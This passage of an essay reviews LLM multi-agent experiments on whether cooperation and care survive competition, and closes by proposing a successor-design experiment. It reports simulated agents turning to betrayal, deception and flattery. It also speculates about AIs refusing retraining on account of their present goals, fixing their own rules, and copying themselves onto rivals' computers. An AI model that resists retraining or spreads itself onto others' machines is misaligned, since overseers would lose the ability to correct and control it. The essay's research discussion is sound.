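Giving makes the group richer but lowers the donor's rank. Generous strategies can last only if others reward generosity or refuse to help stingy agents. The results depended strongly on the model. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached higher average scores than populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than populations of GPT-4o. These models are more than two years old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the results show that the same selection rules can lead to different amounts of cooperation, depending on the model.

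Every agent had instructions to end up with as many units as possible. Giving generously was a good strategy for doing that, so the agents that gave generously need not have cared about their partners. The experiment supports the claim that cooperation can survive competition, but it doesn't test whether agents that care about their partners can survive it.

### A village without kindness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, simulated a village of 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, who had to earn enough each day at one of three factories to stay alive. Residents could share information, give each other resources or attack each other. The researchers used instructions in the prompt to strengthen or remove one of the residents' ten values at a time, such as benevolence, security, power or tradition.

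Removing benevolence from everyone made the population collapse quickly. An ordinary village was an estimated 19 residents above the size at which it would tend to die out. Without benevolence, the gap was only about 5, so a much smaller setback could wipe out the village. In villages where only some residents lacked benevolence, outcomes worsened abruptly once their share reached about a quarter.

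Other results were more mixed. Emphasizing power coincided with more betrayal and deception, but removing it made the village more fragile. Removing tradition made the village more robust. Emphasizing benevolence led to more cooperation but also more flattery, and lowered average output per resident from about 1.3 to 1.2.

That drop in output, about 8 percent, looks like a disadvantage of caring. A benevolent village would fall behind a richer rival in calm times but might outlast it in a crisis. Which does better over the long run depends on how frequent and severe the crises are.

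Zhang and colleagues measured how whole villages fared but did not report whether kind residents outlived unkind ones in the same village. An unkind resident might do well by exploiting its neighbours even as it helps to destroy the village, so we can't infer how individuals fare from how their villages do. Scarcity also made cooperation unusually important, and the researchers warn that richer or better governed communities might behave differently. Values set by a prompt also may not last, since a model may follow them only loosely.

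### When agents choose their own successors

The people and models in these experiments had little control over who came after them. Training changed El and Zou's models from outside, and the rules of the donor game decided who survived. A more capable agent might foresee that training for sales would make it deceptive, and refuse because of its present goals. It would stay honest but could still lose share to a deceptive rival. If the rival's 6.3 percent gain in sales made it grow 6.3 percent more in every generation, the honest agent's standing relative to the rival would halve in about 11 generations.

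Powerful AIs may be less prone than people to giving in, but more exposed to replacement. Many of the people who took the money from the leprosy patient wavered from round to round. An AI that could permanently fix its own rules might never waver, however many chances it had to give in. But a successful AI could also copy itself onto a rival's computers in a day, whereas a firm that cares may take years to go bankrupt.

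The excuse that someone else will do it anyway could also become less convincing. It persuaded people most when any of ten traders could serve the whole market. If only three AIs can strip a galaxy or build a dangerous weapon, each can be fairly sure that its own choice matters. But with thousands of similar AIs, each would be in much the same position as the traders, and might have even better reason to believe that another would replace it.

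A closer test would start with AI agents that differ only in whether they want to protect a weaker population. The agents would design their own successors, and lineages that earned more would get more computing power. Some agents would have to spend on protection every round, while others could save and spend later. Researchers could compare how much each lineage owned after many generations and check whether those that had saved still protected anyone.
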